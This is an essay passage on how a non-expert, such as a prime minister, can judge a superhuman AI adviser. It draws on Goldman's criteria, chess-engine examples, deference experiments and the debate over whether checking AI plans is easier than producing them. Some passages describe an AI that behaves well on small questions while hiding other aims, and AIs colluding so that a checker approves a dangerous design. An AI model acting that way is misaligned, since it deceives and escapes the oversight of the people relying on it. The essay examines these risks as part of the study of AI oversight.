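In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of both experts by people qualified to judge them, signs of bias, and track records. Some of these remain much more reliable than others when the expert is a superhuman AI.

A novice usually can't assess experts' arguments directly, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how their exchange goes. If one expert answers every point and the other can't, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because a well-coached witness has them too. In an AI they are almost no evidence of knowledge, because a language model can answer any objection at once, and people in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed when its claims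 were false. Out-arguing a human expert is therefore very weak evidence that an AI knows more. A debate between two equally strong AIs is more informative, within the limits found in the debate experiments.

Agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. If one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

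P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false).

Suppose three AIs each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and the odds on a claim start out even. One AI's "yes" raises them to 4 to 1. If the three make their mistakes independently, three yeses raise them to 64 to 1. But if the second and third always repeat the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. They also stay there if the other two agree with the first only 60 per cent of the time, as long as they agree equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. AIs trained on much the same text, or on each other's answers, may come close to this. A left-leaning voter who consulted all five models in the Japanese election test would have learned little more than by consulting one.

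In Goldman's account, appraisals and credentials are also forms of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. This works badly when a candidate is better than the examiners. A Go examiner in 2015 might well have marked AlphaGo's Move 37 as a mistake. Other AIs could do the appraising, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of superhuman AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) that sufficiently advanced AIs might cooperate with each other instead. In his example, an AI that checks designs approves a dangerous one because the AI that designed it has committed to sharing the gains.

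Bias is often the easiest thing for a novice to check for. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company funding. The prime minister can find out which company built her AI adviser and what it stands to gain from her decision. She can test for flattery by having aides ask the same question from different points of view. But she can't use these checks to find out whether the AI has aims of its own.

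The remaining evidence is the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best source even for judging human experts. An ordinary person today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right has good evidence of expertise without becoming an astronomer. This works just as well for a superhuman AI, as long as everyone can see the results. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about the problem and, as its title indicates, recommends giving it up.

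### Predicting the result but not the moves

Stockfish has about the best track record an adviser could have. The club player can predict that it will beat her, even though she would have to play as well as it does to predict its next move. At her rating of about 1958, the Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of more than 99.99 per cent against her.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to their book about superhuman AI. They argue that the better an AI is at steering towards a goal, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the goal. They add that a surprising move by a stronger player implies something about the position that the weaker player didn't know. When the engine recommends the king move and the club player can't see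 the point, she should usually raise her opinion of the move rather than lower her opinion of the engine.

A novice can rationally trust Stockfish's advice because she knows the engine's goal. Its programmers built it to win at chess, it gives every user the same evaluations, and anyone can look up its results. She could let it play a whole game for her and bet on the outcome without understanding a single move. The bet is less safe if she plays the later moves herself, because Stockfish's record comes from games in which it chose every move.

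The same argument is much less reassuring when the AI is a political adviser. If the AI is very capable, the prime minister can predict that it will achieve its aim, but this is good news only if its aim is the same as hers. She can't use the rent bill's passage or failure to determine whether their aims match.

### Players who ignored a better player

People don't always defer, even when they have excellent reason to. In the experiment by Bouacida and colleagues, tournament players in Lebanon judged how far ahead one side was in a position, choosing from four answers. The two advisers were human. The weak one gave mostly wrong answers, while the strong one, whose rating of 2335 was higher than any participant's, judged about 75 per cent of the positions correctly.

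Players who always copied the strong adviser would have been right 75 per cent of the time. With his advice, the stronger half of the players improved from 42 to 51 per cent correct, and the weaker half from 31 to 43 per cent. When players knew the advice was his and it contradicted their own answer, the stronger half still kept their answer 53 per cent of the time and the weaker half 47 per cent. Another 12 per cent of the time, the weaker players moved towards his answer without matching it, which gained them nothing when he was right.

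The stronger players didn't use the advice well either. They lost less by ignoring it mainly because they had less to gain. Bouacida and colleagues estimate that a sensible policy would have added another 22 percentage points for the stronger half and 30 for the weaker half. The difference between the two halves is statistically significant over the whole experiment, but not among the players who knew which adviser they had.

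When the players didn't know which adviser they had, they were no better at telling good advice from bad. In that case, the advice was right 45 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than the stronger half of the players were on their own. Yet when the advice contradicted their answers, the stronger half kept their own 80 per cent of the time. They might have deferred more to an engine, since chess players treat engines as the final authority, but the experiment didn't test this.

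### How long does a track record have to be?

Suppose a leader thinks her adviser is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or 70 per cent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 90 per cent rate by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each failure divides them by 3 (0.3/0.1). Twelve successes in a row would bring the odds to about 20 to 1 ((9/7)^12 = 20.4).

But even the better adviser has only a 28 per cent chance of being right twelve times in a row (0.9^12), and one failure cancels the evidence from more than four successes. With failures included, the better adviser needs more than 25 cases on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. This assumes that the leader can always tell whether the advice was right. If she misjudges one result in five, the advisers will seem to be right 74 and 62 per cent of the time, and she will need more than 90 cases.

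Stockfish can play that many games in an afternoon. A prime minister might face three decisions a year as important as the rent bill, or twelve in a four-year term, and she may learn the results of the last few only after leaving office. The decisions also aren't independent. If the adviser has misunderstood her coalition partner, it may be wrong about every decision that involves the partner.

She doesn't always need to tell the two advisers apart. If good advice gains her one unit and bad advice loses her two, even the 70 per cent adviser is worth following, because she gains 0.1 units on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 2). The 70 per cent adviser stops being worth following when the loss from a mistake is more than about 2.3 times the gain from a success, and the 90 per cent adviser when it is more than nine times the gain. Which adviser she has matters only when the ratio of loss to gain is between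 those two figures. She can therefore accept a short track record for a decision she can easily reverse, but not for one that could bring down her government.

A short record can also be enough if the successes are unlikely to be luck. Goldman points out that many questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor who repeatedly picks the right drug from tens of thousands isn't guessing. Similarly, correctly naming the eleven members who will rebel against a bill is much stronger evidence of an adviser's skill than correctly predicting that the bill will pass.

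### From small matters to large ones

The leader could build a longer record by asking the adviser hundreds of minor questions, such as which committee will delay a bill. But success at these doesn't guarantee success with a coalition crisis, because an AI can learn from many past committee votes but very few crises like hers. The record may also come from an earlier version of the AI that the developer has since replaced.

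A more troubling possibility is that the adviser behaves well only when little is at stake. MIRI's essay argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them, so they can't rely on its behaviour to learn what it wants to hide. Suppose the leader sees a 5 per cent chance that her adviser is highly competent but has other aims, and will help her only until something important enough comes up. On minor questions, such an adviser would give the same advice as an equally competent loyal one, so even a thousand successes would not change the odds of her having one rather than the other.

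This doesn't show that such an adviser is likely, but it means that reassurance about its aims has to come from somewhere else, such as inspecting the network or knowing how the developer trained it. Chess players don't have this problem with Stockfish, because the engine has no information that distinguishes a world championship game from a casual one.

### Scoring strategic advice

Big decisions are rare, so one way to test an adviser sooner is to score the forecasts behind its advice. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The adviser's forecast of a 55 per cent chance that the coalition partner accepts the full bill in June would score about 0.20 if the partner accepts (0.45²) and 0.30 if it doesn't (0.55²). Lower scores are better, and an adviser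 gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities it believes.

One forecast is weak evidence, but the prime minister could ask for twenty more with every recommendation, for example about next month's polls or what particular city councillors will say. Within a few months she would have a record of how well her adviser understands her parliament. Someone other than the adviser should choose the questions, because it could improve its score by picking easy ones. Even then, the score would measure how well the adviser predicts events, which isn't quite the same as how good its plans are.

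By early 2025, AI forecasters had done surprisingly well in some experiments, and AI models have become far more capable since. But good scores on general questions are only indirect evidence of how well they can forecast what one parliament will do. Forecasting organisations have also found it hard to produce estimates that matter for decisions, and decision-makers often ignore the ones that do.

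Another proposal from 2025 is to let a better judge score the strategy itself. An AI recommends a strategy, and everyone agrees that whichever AI is most trusted ten years from now will grade it. Forecasters predict that grade now, so the leader can consider their prediction before she decides. A simpler test is to give the advising AI an imaginary news story about a crisis and see whether its probabilities change sensibly.

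A critic of the proposal doubted that people would gain enough confidence in such an AI to use it, because strategic judgement is so hard to test. Its author replied that people should be just as suspicious of human strategists, most of whom would refuse to be tested. That is a fair answer, but the future judge will be no better than anyone else at seeing what the rejected option would have led to, and it may share the adviser's blind spots if the two were trained similarly.

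### Is checking easier than finding?

People would need to rely less on an adviser's record if they could check its plans directly. AI safety researchers have long disputed whether people could do this.

Yudkowsky thinks people can't check the plans that matter most to him. These are plans for what he calls pivotal acts, actions decisive enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. If people can't already carry out such an act, MIRI's essay argues, the AI must have found it using facts about the world they don't know, so they can't work out from their own knowledge what the plan would do. An AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because they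 don't know the physics.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replies that this claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but is trivial to check.

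Critics answered that these examples leave out deception. Subtle errors can survive for years even when nobody is hiding them, as when mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before someone found the flaw. A deceptive adviser will look for flaws of this kind. The counterargument is that useless computer hardware that passes every test would be harder to design than hardware that works, and that people could still recognise a good argument against the fake if someone showed it to them, which is also the hope behind debate.

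John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that checking often fails even without deception. He thinks most things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have flaws that would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't notice the flaws when he bought them because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI to get work with similar unnoticed flaws.

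Some readers replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim, since checking can be easier than finding without being easy. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is still far better than one its owner could build, and the AI's plan for the rent bill may be better than the prime minister's own even if she overlooks a weakness in it. This is a good answer if she can live with the flaws. It doesn't help if one of them is disastrous, because then she needs to be able to find it, however much harder it would have been to write the plan herself.

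In chess, the answer depends on the move. A student who would never have found the queen sacrifice in the fork puzzle can still confirm it within a minute, because the gain comes after three moves. This fits Christiano's view that checking is generally easier than finding. Checking the king move is hardly easier than finding it, since both require judging the same quiet position. The club player can test the move by having engines play the position out, but a plan that takes effect only once cannot be tested this way.

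The chess evidence applies much less to Yudkowsky's case. Stockfish isn't designed to mislead anyone, and the liars in the Deception Chess games were people rated only several hundred points above the player they advised. The experiment that Miller and colleagues proposed, with a superhuman adviser that secretly tries to make the player lose, would come closer. But the player in that experiment could lose a hundred games while learning which advice to distrust, and nobody would get that many attempts at a pivotal act.
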